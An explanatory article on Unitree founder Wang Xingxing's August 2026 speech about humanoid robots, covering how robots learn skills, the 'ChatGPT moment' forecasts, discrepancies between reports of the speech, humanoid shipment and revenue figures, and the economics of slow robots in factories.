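# Unitree's "From Exhibits to Products" speech: what humanoid robots still lack

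## Who is Unitree, and how do humanoid robots learn to move and work?

"From Exhibits to Products: The Next Decade of the Humanoid Robot Industry" is a speech that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, gave at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with a trunk, two arms and, in most designs, two legs. Unitree shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other company, but Wang used the speech to explain why humanoids cannot do useful work in unfamiliar places. His subject was embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot. His argument is hard to follow without knowing a little about how engineers get robots to do things and what Unitree has been good at so far.

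### Wang Xingxing and his company

Wang comes from Ningbo, on China's east coast. He became interested in robots at the age of ten, when he saw television footage of experiments by Marc Raibert, the founder of the American firm Boston Dynamics, according to Campbell's *The Robots Cometh* (2026). As a postgraduate student between 2013 and 2016, he developed a robot dog, XDog, choosing the motors, designing the circuit boards and writing the software. Videos of XDog spread around the world in June 2016. Wang, who was then working for the drone maker DJI, quit and found an early investor, according to the company history on Unitree's *About Us* page. He was 26. The draft prospectus for Unitree's share sale, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives the company's registration date as 26 August 2016 and its registered capital as 100,000 yuan (about $15,000).

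For seven years Unitree's robots walked on four legs. Laikago appeared in 2017, and the cheaper and faster A1 in 2020. In February 2021, 24 A1s in bull costumes danced on the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show and China's most-watched television programme. Unitree still sells more robot dogs than humanoids, with 33,294 dogs and 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

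Unitree's first humanoid, the full-size H1, went on sale in August 2023. The smaller G1 followed in May 2024, and its basic version starts at 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,600). Two more families, the R1 and the H2, came out in 2025, and the R1 starts at 29,900 yuan. Unitree says it can offer these prices because it designs and makes the main parts itself, including motors and gearboxes. Humanoids brought in 2% of its core revenue in 2023 and 52% in 2025, while total revenue grew from 159 million yuan to 1.7 billion.

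In January 2025, sixteen H1s danced alongside human performers at the televised Gala, and a video of the dance made Unitree famous in the robotics industry overnight (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*). Less than a month later, Wang sat in the front row at a meeting of entrepreneurs with President Xi Jinping. At the 2026 Gala, twenty-four G1s and one H2 gave a more athletic performance, a martial-arts routine in which robots vaulted over tables and somersaulted to heights of more than three metres.

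### How a robot learns a backflip

Unitree says in one line of its prospectus that staff designed the movements for the 2025 dance to suit the choreography and used AI training to get the robots to perform them, and that the robots then took up their positions and changed formation automatically. The performance was therefore rehearsed, but the robots were not simply playing back a recording.

Training produces a policy, the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For a dance or a backflip, the policy takes in measurements such as the angle of each joint and the tilt of the trunk, and outputs a command for each motor, many times a second. If a foot lands badly, the readings change and so do the commands, so a good policy can correct a stumble that a fixed recording could not.

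Engineers usually obtain such a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The policy starts out more or less random. It receives a reward for staying upright and keeping close to the designed movement, and a penalty for falling. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A real robot would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn anything, so the training takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where many virtual copies can fall at the same time without damage.

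Problems arise when a policy moves from the simulator to the real robot, because no simulated robot matches the real one exactly. Unitree names two standard remedies. In system identification, engineers measure the real robot and correct the simulator until the two behave alike. In domain randomization, they deliberately vary the simulated conditions, such as the grip of the floor or the weight of a leg, so that the policy has to work across a range that, with luck, includes the real robot.

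Backflips suit this method very well. The robot mostly needs information about its own body, which its sensors supply. The floor is flat and still, and people have chosen the target movement beforehand, so the score is easy to write. In March 2024 an H1 did a standing backflip, which Unitree counts as the first by a full-size humanoid with electric motors. Gordon (2026) reported in *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460% on its trading* that, days before its shares began to trade, the company showed a robot that it said could beat human records for running speed and jumping height.

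### How a robot learns to pick up a medicine box

Suppose someone in bed asks a robot for the medicine box on the table. Roboticists call this manipulation, the handling of objects. A person finds it far easier than a backflip, but nearly everything that made the backflip tractable for a robot is missing here. The robot must find the box among the other things on the table, work out which way it lies, move a hand to the right spot, and grip hard enough to hold the cardboard without crushing it. The box may be half under a newspaper, or so nearly empty that it slides away at a touch. Nobody could have put these facts into the policy beforehand, so the robot has to get them from its cameras as it works and act on a reading that may be slightly wrong.

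One way to teach the task is imitation learning, in which the policy copies human demonstrations. A person repeatedly steers the robot's arms through the job while a computer records the camera images and the arm movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it responds to each recorded image with roughly the movement the person made. This can work quickly for boxes and tables like the ones in the demonstrations. But a small error brings the hand to a position that isn't in the recordings, where the policy has little to copy and its next error is likely to be bigger.

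Reinforcement learning can help here too. The policy receives a reward when the robot lifts the box off the table and a penalty when the robot drops it. Because the policy fails in many ways during practice, it may also learn to recover. But the simulator must now reproduce how a fingertip slips on cardboard, and someone must write a suitable scoring rule for each task, one for the medicine box and another for the door handle. Unitree combines the two methods, as many developers do.

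Neither method by itself ensures that a robot can handle a different box on a different table. Success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data is called generalization, and much of Wang's speech is about it. The industry hopes to achieve it mainly through two kinds of model.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, given a picture of a table and the instruction "Pick up the medicine box," it outputs arm movements. VLAs are attractive because developers can train the language and vision parts on enormous stores of text and pictures before any robot is involved. The model may then recognize a medicine box even if no robot recording contained that brand, but that doesn't mean it can grasp the box.

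A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, so that a robot can choose its actions. Given the picture of the table and a proposed movement, it might predict that reaching from the left will knock the box to the floor, or that reaching from above will lift it. A second component then selects the reach from above. A VLA skips the prediction and goes straight from the scene to a movement. Unitree also thinks robots could practice inside a world model's predictions, which would save engineers some of the expense of collecting data on real machines.

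Unitree has published models of both kinds for anyone to use, one built around a world model in September 2025 and a VLA in January 2026. It also describes a third approach, in which a large, slow model plans and a small, fast one controls the movement. The company acknowledges that the field has not agreed on an approach, and its decision to back two at once suggests only that it does not know which is best either.

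### Why the first skill says little about the second

The Chinese industry calls the software that keeps a robot balanced and coordinates its limbs the "cerebellum", and the software that understands a scene, makes a plan and carries out a task the "brain". Unitree says in its prospectus that its early research spending went mainly into the robot's body and the cerebellum, and that it began to strengthen work on the brain only in 2024. As of May 2026 it had not put its own general-purpose brain model into its products at scale, though it was testing the model in places such as its own factory. At the time, it planned to invest 4.2 billion yuan from the share sale, almost half of it in developing robot models, which suggests it did not think its dancing robots were nearly ready for housework.

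Unitree regards stable, complex movement as a precondition for complex work. This is surely right, since a robot that falls while reaching for the medicine box can't deliver it. Acrobatics are also a severe test of motors, joints and control software. But while the somersaults at the Gala are good evidence that the body is strong and quick enough, they are almost no evidence about whether the robot could find the box. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Wang himself said in August that his robots needed retraining for every new task and were less efficient than human workers.

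In November 2026 Wang announced that two Unitree robots had fought each other without human control, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). A world model processed the camera images and selected the moves during the fight. This goes a little beyond rehearsed movement, because an opponent does not follow choreography. Still, the robots had only a dozen to about 20 actions to select from. Fighting also requires less precision than fetching a medicine box, because a punch can land five centimetres off target and still connect, while a grasp that far off would miss the box.

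### The "ChatGPT moment"

Wang and others use the phrase "ChatGPT moment" to describe how far humanoid robots still have to go. It means the point at which a technology becomes widely useful to ordinary people, as chatbots did after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), the expression followed an older one. In 2023 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, compared ChatGPT to the arrival of the iPhone and spoke of AI's "iPhone moment", and ChatGPT soon became the standard comparison itself.

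Huang also did much to link the phrase to robots. In January 2025 he introduced Cosmos, an Nvidia platform for developing robots, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* quotes him as saying there that "the ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner". At the same show a year later, an Nvidia press release quoted him as saying the moment was "here", but on stage he said it was "nearly here", a discrepancy noted by Fortune (2026). Huang has a financial interest in the forecast, because Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers, and one of its chips is to go into a version of Unitree's H2 for research institutions.

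People also mean different things by a "ChatGPT moment". Huang's press statement, quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), ties it to machines that "begin to understand, reason and act in the real world", which is loose enough to cover robots that already exist. The sceptical commentary in OODA Loop's *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* takes the comparison literally. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of launching, and if Huang meant adoption at that speed, the wait will be much longer. Fortune adds that the underlying language models had existed for several years before ChatGPT, and that making them easy to use made much of the difference. Ease of use alone couldn't spread robots that quickly, because somebody has to manufacture and deliver each one.

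Wang defines the "ChatGPT moment" for robots as the point when a robot can do roughly 80% of what people ask of it, by voice or text, in roughly 80% of unfamiliar places. He told Campbell in July 2026 that large-scale commercial use could begin "gradually" once robots had passed this point. Unlike ChatGPT's moment, which was its arrival in the mass market, Wang's would therefore come before robots reach the mass market.

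Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, and closed that day 460% above their offer price. The next day, Wang told the conference in Beijing that the ChatGPT moment for robots might be two or three years away, or as many as ten.

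## What did Wang Xingxing say in the speech?

On 19 August Wang attended the ceremony in Shanghai that opened trading in Unitree's shares. The next morning he was the first speaker at the conference's main forum in Beijing. He began by presenting Unitree's robots, with videos, and didn't discuss when they would be useful until the second half. NetEase, a Chinese internet company, published a long transcript the same day, in 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026). Electronic Products World, a trade magazine, printed a near-transcript at the end of October. The argument is the same in both texts, but some words and dates differ.

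### Exhibits and products

The title nearly rhymes in Chinese, with *zhanpin* (exhibit) and *chanpin* (product). Wang used the pair more as a slogan than as defined terms, so readers have to infer their meaning from his examples. Unitree has sold thousands of humanoids, so he can't have meant the distinction to be whether people buy the robots.

An exhibit here is a robot that performs under conditions people have arranged. Wang described two such performances from early 2026. For the kung-fu routine at the Spring Festival Gala, Unitree recorded dozens of martial-arts moves in advance and trained the robots on them. In February, about 49 robots gave a fully automatic show at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing. He was clearly proud of both. He said the kung-fu video had tens of billions of views overseas, which would be several for every person on Earth.

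A product would be a robot that does useful work for its owner in a home or factory that its makers have never seen. The Yangcheng Evening News paraphrased Wang as seeing robots move out of laboratories and exhibition halls and into the real world. Some of the machines he showed already have a use outside the exhibition hall, but they are not humanoids that do chores in unfamiliar homes. One is the As2-W, a rainproof robot dog on wheels that weighs about 20 kg and is meant partly for hikers. Another is the GD01, a walking machine more than three metres tall that carries a person and costs at least 3.9 million yuan (about $580,000). Wang compared it to an off-road vehicle and said it was not for homes or cities.

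### The argument

Wang did not number his points, and at different moments he called three different things the biggest bottleneck. Put in order, his argument runs like this:

1. Robots can already do simple work. Unitree started working with a car factory in 2024 and has robots on trial in its own plant, and they can manage some simple assembly.
2. They are slower than people, and engineers must retrain them for each new task. Wang gave this as the main reason why Unitree had not promoted them on a large scale.
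3. The cause is weak generalization. With enough data and training in one fixed setting, a model's success rate can approach 100%, but it drops steeply if the object or the surroundings change even slightly.
4. The cause of weak generalization is poor input-output alignment, which is Wang's term for how closely a model's perceptions and commands match the real robot and its surroundings. A robot gets the general direction of a movement right, then goes wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres.
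5. More data should help, and so should a self-evolution loop, in which an AI agent writes robot code, tests it in simulation and on robots, and improves it from scored results.
6. The breakthrough, when robots pass Wang's 80% test, may take two or three years if things go quickly, and five or even ten if they go slowly. Wang had already proposed this test in March at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, according to Sina's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026).

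To support the claim about alignment, Wang compared robots with chatbots. A language model receives and returns text as numbers, so the word it chooses reaches the screen intact, even if it is the wrong word. Wang called this "lossless". But a robot's camera gives only an approximate position for the medicine box, and its motors carry out commands only approximately. In his example, the hand has almost closed on the object when a small error, or a touch that the robot fails to interpret, ruins the grasp.

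Errors in the camera and motors plausibly explain why grasping is hard, but not quite why generalization is weak. The same errors are present in the fixed setting, where Wang put the success rate close to 100%. Training there presumably taught the model to allow for them, but it is unclear why that allowance fails in another room.

Wang said that there is only as much AI as there is data, especially good data. He wanted a huge amount of general data for the first stage of training and a smaller amount recorded from physical robots to match the model to the physical world. But a year earlier, he had complained at the same conference that the industry paid too much attention to data and too little to model design, according to the English text of that speech in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*. The two views are compatible, since a well-designed model still needs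 data, but anyone who heard both speeches might wonder whether he now thinks good data or good model design is in shorter supply.

He spent longer on the self-evolution loop. People would set the rules and constraints and supply the tools. A leading AI model would then search for recent papers and open-source projects, write robot control code, and test it in simulation and then on a real robot. An AI model and human judges would score the result, and the model writing the code would use the scores for its next attempt. Wang thought the human judges mattered because people can tell at a glance whether a robot has done something well.

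Gao (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, lists the advantages Wang claimed for the loop. It would improve whenever the underlying AI models did, and it could use simulated, real-world and human data together. Every robot in service would add test results, and skills would accumulate, whereas today a team may develop one and then discard it. Wang said that coding agents already write simple reinforcement-learning programs fairly well. However, NetEase noted that the slide presenting the scheme was labelled 预研, or "preliminary research", and the slide also carried the name "V1.0". His main remedy was therefore a plan with a small working example. It also addresses the effort of retraining more directly than the problem of the last few millimetres, since writing code faster would not by itself give a robot a better sense of touch.

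### The demonstrations

Wang was frank about the faults of most of what he showed. In the first of the more ambitious videos, a robot generated movements from spoken orders, such as to hold out both arms, walk forward a few steps and come back. For each order, the system took several seconds to recognize the speech, send it to remote computers, generate a movement there, check that the movement was sound and send it back to the robot. The same order might also produce a slightly different movement the next day. That would hardly matter on a stage, but it could be a nuisance on an assembly line, where the next machine needs the part in the same place every time. The system generated only movements and could not pick anything up.

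In another video, a robot tidied a meeting room. Wang liked this job because every company has meeting rooms and the work is useful and not especially difficult. One model handled seven or eight different tasks and switched between them by itself, and the robot kept going when somebody interfered. He said the video was a single take without cuts. But the robot was slow and its movements were not very smooth, because the model had to work out each step as it went.

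The meeting-room demonstration was probably the most impressive thing Wang showed. Unitree had collected its data and trained the model in one meeting room. People could then mess up the room however they liked, and the robot would tidy it. The robot could handle new arrangements of objects, which a recorded routine could not do, but it was still working in a familiar room. Wang's own test requires success in unfamiliar places, so a fair trial would have used a different meeting room.

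A third video combined speech with physical work. Wang asked a robot to put the medicine box "up here". The robot replied that it would move the blue box from the third shelf, and when he asked how many boxes it could see, it counted three and gave their colours. Wang had not said which box he wanted, and he did not explain why the robot chose the blue one. He said that it could handle interference and was not repeating a fixed movement. This is the only demonstration in the group for which he admitted no particular weakness, but he gave no success rate, and one successful fetch does not show how often the robot succeeds.

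The most spectacular robot, which Unitree calls Superman, had the least to do with Wang's argument. Unitree had shown the record-beating machine just before its shares began to trade. Wang put its running speed at 12.65 metres per second. China Daily's *Unitree unveils 'Superman' humanoid robot with vertical jump of 2 meters* (2026) gives the company's figure as 12.66 and says the robot jumped two metres from a standing start. An improved version of the H1 had passed 10 metres per second only in April. Wang said that Unitree had built Superman in a little over three months, and that it was a research prototype the company had not formally released. Outsiders can't check the numbers yet. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) reports that Unitree published no detailed test protocol covering details such as the running surface or whether the robot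 could repeat the result.

If the figures are accurate, Unitree's hardware is improving extremely fast. That fits Wang's claim that the difficulty is no longer the hardware, although a robot's sprinting performance is a poor guide to the quality of its hands.

### The hopeful half

Wang was still optimistic. He said that the mismatch between models and the real world would certainly be solved within the next few years and only needed time. He presented the self-evolution loop as the start of a new era. At the end, after recalling Unitree's first appearances at the conference in 2017 and 2018, he said that progress would be somewhat faster than he had estimated.

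These remarks are hard to reconcile with the slow end of his forecast. If the main obstacle is sure to be overcome within a few years, it isn't obvious why the breakthrough might take ten. Perhaps he expected other obstacles to follow, or perhaps he was leaving himself a margin for error. In both the NetEase transcript and the account by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, he introduced the range of years with the words "I hope", so the figures are partly a wish rather than purely a calculation.

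Journalists found both optimism and caution in the speech. Baptista, Park and Chen, in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, quoted Wang as saying "We are marching towards a 'ChatGPT moment'", while Quiroz-Gutierrez led with the years still to go. Both accounts are fair, since the moment can be approaching and still be years away. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Baptista and colleagues that Wang had been "notably sober" compared with the mood around the conference and the share sale. By late October Wang was more optimistic and put the wait at one to two years, China Daily reported.

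### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts of the speech disagree most about when Unitree began working on video-based world models. In NetEase's transcript, Wang says that the company started in early 2020, was unhappy with the results by the end of that year, paused the work and resumed it in 2025. A reporter for the business news outlet Yicai, who covered the speech the same morning, also wrote 2020. Electronic Products World gives the same account but puts the start in 2024. If 2020 is correct, Unitree started years before the approach became popular, rather than at about the same time as many others.

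The later date is much more likely. In the version of his August 2025 speech published by Geopolitechs, Wang said that Unitree had experimented with such a model "last year", meaning 2024. DoNews, drawing on China News Service for its report of the speech, also said that the company's push into AI models sped up from early 2024. According to the prospectus, the stronger effort on the robot's "brain" dates from the same year. The renewed work led to *UnifoLM-WMA-0*, Unitree's open world model of September 2025, which was adapted from a video-generation model.

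The earlier date may come from a mishearing, because some of the reports contain obvious ones. In the report by Phoenix, a news site, the Unitree founder says that a robot should work in "any bedroom", but in the two long transcripts he says any unfamiliar environment. Phoenix also attributes "self-purification" (*jinghua*) to the loop, which sounds almost the same in Chinese as "self-evolution" (*jinhua*).

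Other differences affect the argument more. For the first stage of training, NetEase's text gives only internet data as an example of the material. Electronic Products World also includes "data from real people" and reports that Wang called it the more important kind by volume. The Yangcheng Evening News mentions both too, so Wang probably did. The omission matters because a recording of someone opening a medicine box is much closer to a robot's task than most internet data.

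Several reporters also wrote that a robot's errors accumulate from one step to the next. In the two long transcripts, Wang says only that each input and output brings some deviation and loss. The reporters' claim is stronger because a robot that keeps looking at its hand might correct an early error before it grows.

The English coverage is also slightly inaccurate. Baptista and colleagues reported that Unitree's biggest investment was in world models and that the company was "lagging behind" in applying AI to the physical world. In both Chinese texts, the biggest investment is in AI models generally. Wang's remark about lagging appears in both, but it is about the use of AI across robotics, and he made it to explain why a robot that helps write its own code would be worth building.

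## Who buys humanoid robots today, and why are so few at work in factories?

Caixin's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that humanoids are not ready for large-scale factory work because they are slow and need retraining, the two faults Wang named at the conference. Unitree has still sold thousands of them. Most buyers can accept these faults because they want the robots for research, teaching or stage shows, not for factory work or chores. Factories are buying more humanoids than a year ago, but they are still a small part of the market.

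### The market in 2026

Two research firms counted the humanoids that makers shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, up 272% from a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firm attributed about 8,400 (44%) to AgiBot, a Shanghai company, and about 5,900 (31%) to Unitree. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000, including about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree. Each company's market share is almost the same in both counts. Counterpoint's total may be higher partly because it appears to include two-armed robots on wheels, which Unitree leaves out of its own figures.

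On either count, Unitree has lost the lead it held in 2025. It says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year. It therefore shipped at least as many in the first six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, but AgiBot still overtook it. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, with the American makers Figure and Tesla shipping a few hundred each or fewer.

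Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the robots and that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand. It expects shipments of nearly 60,000 and revenue of about $1.6 billion for the whole of 2026, which works out at roughly $27,000 per robot.

In January, the bank Morgan Stanley expected 14,000 humanoids to ship in China in 2026. It later doubled its forecast to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The bank said it raised the forecast because the industry had moved from demonstrations to commercial use faster than it expected.

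AgiBot is even more optimistic. In July it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It shipped fewer than 10,000 in the first half, so it would need to ship at least 30,000 in the second, more than the whole world bought in the first half.

### What the buyers do with them

Counterpoint also divided the shipments by use. Entertainment and performance, together with research and the production of training data, made up more than 60%. Service and guidance, which includes work in unstaffed pharmacies, made up about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%, both higher than before. Together, those last two shares of Counterpoint's total equal about 4,000 robots worldwide.

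Companies that produce training data buy humanoids to record demonstrations for imitation learning, betting that robots will be useful later. Leju Robotics, a smaller Chinese maker, has supplied several centres that do this. A robot there may spend all day folding shirts just to produce recordings.

Smart Analytics Global's split looks quite different. It attributes more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, up from about half the year before, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). But "commercial" can cover a robot that dances at the opening of a shopping centre or one that a rental firm hires out for parties. If Smart Analytics Global counts most entertainment as commercial, both firms could be describing the same market. Either way, the combined figure is a poor guide to how many robots do industrial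 work.

Unitree relies on researchers even more than the market as a whole does. Research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Commercial uses such as shopping malls and exhibitions brought in 17.4%, and industry only 9%. The Japanese brokerage Nomura also pointed out that research buyers dominate, according to Ma's *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (2026).

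Unitree earned 868 million yuan (about $130 million) from humanoids in 2025, a little under 160,000 yuan per robot. If industry's share of that revenue stayed at 9% all year, industrial customers paid about 78 million yuan, enough for about 500 robots at the average price. Some of those may well have been on trial rather than in regular use.

Unitree's main customers are robotics researchers, who need a robot that can walk, fall over and get up again, and that lets students run their own programs on it. They don't need one that can already fetch the medicine box, and part of the reason they buy Unitree's humanoids is that getting a robot to do this may be their research project.

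### A profitable business, with thinner profits

Unitree has made good money selling to researchers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, rose from 44% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over the same period, the company went from a small loss to a healthy profit. Until 2026, its spending on research and development grew much more slowly than its sales.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Profit before one-off items (million yuan) | Research and development (million yuan) |
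|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 | −18 | 50 |
| 2024 | 393 | 78 | 70 |
| 2025 | 1,699 | 591 | 145 |
| January to September 2026 | 1,817 | 349 | 263 |

The profit column leaves out one-off items because an accounting charge makes the official net profit misleading. In 2025 Unitree recorded a non-cash expense of 349 million yuan for shares set aside for staff, which cut that year's net profit to 278 million yuan. The charge also explains why net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 271% higher than a year earlier, while profit before one-off items was 19% lower.

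Unitree's revenue has kept growing in 2026, but much more slowly than in 2025, when it rose 333%. The nine-month and third-quarter figures imply first-half revenue of about 1,152 million yuan, up 49% and slightly above the company's May forecast. Third-quarter revenue rose 70% to 665 million yuan. But the quarter's net profit fell 17% to 113 million yuan, while research and development spending rose 250% to 127 million, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026).

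Unitree spent most of the extra research money on AI models, computing power and staff. In September it released WLA-1.0, an AI model for robots trained on about 2,500 hours of real-world data. Selling expenses also tripled in the first nine months, partly because of the Spring Festival Gala, and Gasgoo calculates that the gross margin fell by about 5.7 percentage points. Unitree is therefore spending much of what it earns from laboratories and shows on trying to build robots that other customers would want.

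### Will the demand last?

A sceptic could call much of the surge in shipments an illusion, because buying a robot to record training data, or to rent out while robots are in fashion, does not show that it can do useful work. These orders may stop if the data prove to be of little use or audiences tire of dancing robots.

Unitree's prospectus gives this view some support. The company links its rapid growth to the worldwide excitement about robots from early 2025, which it says has begun to ease. It also warns that short-term demand, such as robot rental, may fall and set off a price war among makers. It says humanoids do not yet meet a real need among consumers outside certain special uses. Its stock of parts and unsold goods nearly tripled in the first nine months of 2026, to 1,019 million yuan. Gasgoo plausibly takes this as preparation for coming orders, but stocks also rise when goods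 sell more slowly than planned.

Still, Unitree has real customers who pay for its robots. A university that buys a G1 for experiments gets a product that does what it wants. Unitree doesn't depend on a few large orders, since its five biggest customers accounted for only about 12% of revenue. Its profits were also backed by cash, as its operations brought in 670 million yuan more than they used in 2025.

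The second argument seems to me stronger as a description of Unitree's business so far, and the first as a warning about its growth.

The number of robotics laboratories is limited, and each needs only a few robots. To keep growing at anything like its recent pace, Unitree will have to find customers who want robots to do work.

Unitree's sales abroad are also at risk. Customers outside China brought in 44% of its core revenue in 2025, down from 56% in each of the two years before, although the amount more than tripled to 732 million yuan. Caixin put the American share of revenue at 13.3%. Nomura lists tighter access to the American market among the company's risks, and Unitree itself warns that higher tariffs or a place on an American restricted list could reduce its sales. Rivals that sell almost entirely within China are less exposed. Unitree could survive losing all its American revenue,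 but the loss would hurt, and it would be well over what industrial customers paid for its humanoids in 2025.

### Unitree's robots in the factory

Unitree's work with a car factory since 2024 and the trials in its own plant have not led to large orders. In February 2026 Wang said Unitree was trying to get robots to help make robots, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing*. The robots had trouble when they had to carry out a long series of tasks by themselves rather than repeat one task.

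The way failures add up over many steps explains much of this. If a job has 20 steps and one failure spoils it, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish the job only about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time. A success rate for one step can therefore make a robot seem far more capable than it is, although a robot that notices a mistake and tries again can do much better.

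Unitree's own choices also played a part. The company says in its prospectus that by the end of 2025 it had not collected real-world data or trained robots in factories on a large scale, partly because it was unclear which data would be needed. It spent only 8.5% of its 2025 revenue on research and development. Its slow progress in factories is therefore weaker evidence about humanoids in general than if it had tried hard and failed.

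People, mainly outsourced workers, assemble most of Unitree's robots. The company paid 68 million yuan for outsourced assembly labour in 2025, three and a half times as much as in 2024, but this was only 4% of revenue. Unitree's plant is a good place to test robots, but the company has no urgent need for them there, because it would not save much even if they took over all the assembly work.

### Other makers' robots at work

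UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, has tried harder than Unitree to sell to factories. Its first industrial test began in July 2024, when a 135-centimetre prototype called Walker S Lite spent 21 days moving materials at a plant of the carmaker Geely. The robot moved slowly, needed QR codes to navigate, and reached only 20% of a human worker's efficiency, according to China Daily's *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn*.

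UBTech's robots work at about half of human speed, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. That is a large improvement since the Geely trial, if the two figures measure the same thing. UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aimed to make 10,000 in 2026, but Counterpoint puts its deliveries in the first half of that year at only about a thousand.

AgiBot's numbers are more impressive but harder to interpret. In July 2025 the company livestreamed three hours of its A2-W robots, which have arms but roll on wheels, moving boxes between assembly stations in a factory. The robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). But that was the output of a team of robots, so we can't compare it with one person's without knowing the size of the team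 and the length of the shift.

A year later, AgiBot had robots sorting good products from faulty ones in a factory, with a stated success rate of 100%. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks each. This partly answers Wang's complaint about retraining, because a factory with 50 identical workstations would need the slow setup only once. But the copies all do the same task. A factory that changes its products every three months would still lose a week or two each time at best, and possibly much longer.

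Other Chinese companies described similar work to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, in August 2026. DexForce said its machines were accurate to within millimetres and could correct for a phone lying at an angle. Lumos Robotics was using robots to assemble important modules in its own factory and planned to move on to final assembly. X Square Robot, which focuses on housework, said the longest any of its robots had stayed in a home was one month. It was testing robots in hundreds of homes and expected to start selling the service gradually in 2027.

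These examples leave little doubt that robots with arms and cameras can now do some factory work, but they are weaker evidence that the work is profitable. All the figures come from the makers or from favorable accounts of their projects, and none show how often a person had to step in. Marco Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told TechSpot that many of the deployments in China were still proof-of-concept demonstrations. TechSpot adds that most are state-funded pilot projects or tests of an idea.

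A factory may still take a slow robot because the state pays part of the bill, or because its managers want experience before the robots improve. Nicole Yang of DexForce said many workers no longer want such boring jobs. UBTech also gains, because every robot in service sends back data that can improve later robots. But a maker that wants the data may offer terms it could not afford on thousands of robots.

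### How much work does a slow robot save?

Few humanoid robots work in factories partly because they are slow, and partly because someone has to deal with their failures. Suppose a worker moves a box every 30 seconds, while a robot takes 60 seconds per attempt and fails 5% of the time. Each time it fails, the robot stops and a worker spends two minutes fixing the problem.

On average, each attempt then takes 60 seconds plus 5% of two minutes, or 66 seconds. The robot makes between 54 and 55 attempts an hour and moves about 52 boxes. Its failures take about five and a half minutes of the worker's time, enough to move 11 boxes. The robot therefore adds a net 41 boxes or so an hour, roughly a third of what a person moves.

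The table shows the same calculation for other cases. The two speeds were reported for UBTech's robots, while the success rates and the two-minute delay are assumptions.

| Speed compared with a person | Success rate | Boxes moved per hour | Staff minutes lost per hour | Net gain in boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 22 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 50% | 80% | 34 | 17.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95% | 52 | 5.5 | 41 |
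| 50% | 99% | 58 | 1.2 | 56 |

At a success rate of 80%, which would be remarkable in a stranger's kitchen, the robot saves no labour on the production line. It moves 34 boxes an hour, but the worker could have moved 34 boxes in the time spent on its failures. Each failure takes as much of the worker's time as four successes save, so the robot has to succeed more than 80% of the time to save any labour. A faster robot would not help, because it would also fail more often per hour.

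Robots can also work longer hours than people. In 20 hours, the robot with a 95% success rate would contribute about 820 boxes, fewer than the 960 that a person moves in an eight-hour shift. At 99%, it would contribute about 1,120, more than the person. However, somebody would have to be present at night to deal with the failures, and the calculation excludes the price of the robot, its maintenance and the weeks of setup.

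The two-minute delay matters as much as the success rate. A fairly clumsy robot might still be worth having if it could recover from most failures by itself, or if one person could restart it remotely in ten seconds. But on an assembly line, one dropped part can cause a jam that leaves a whole row of people waiting.

### Why not use a different machine?

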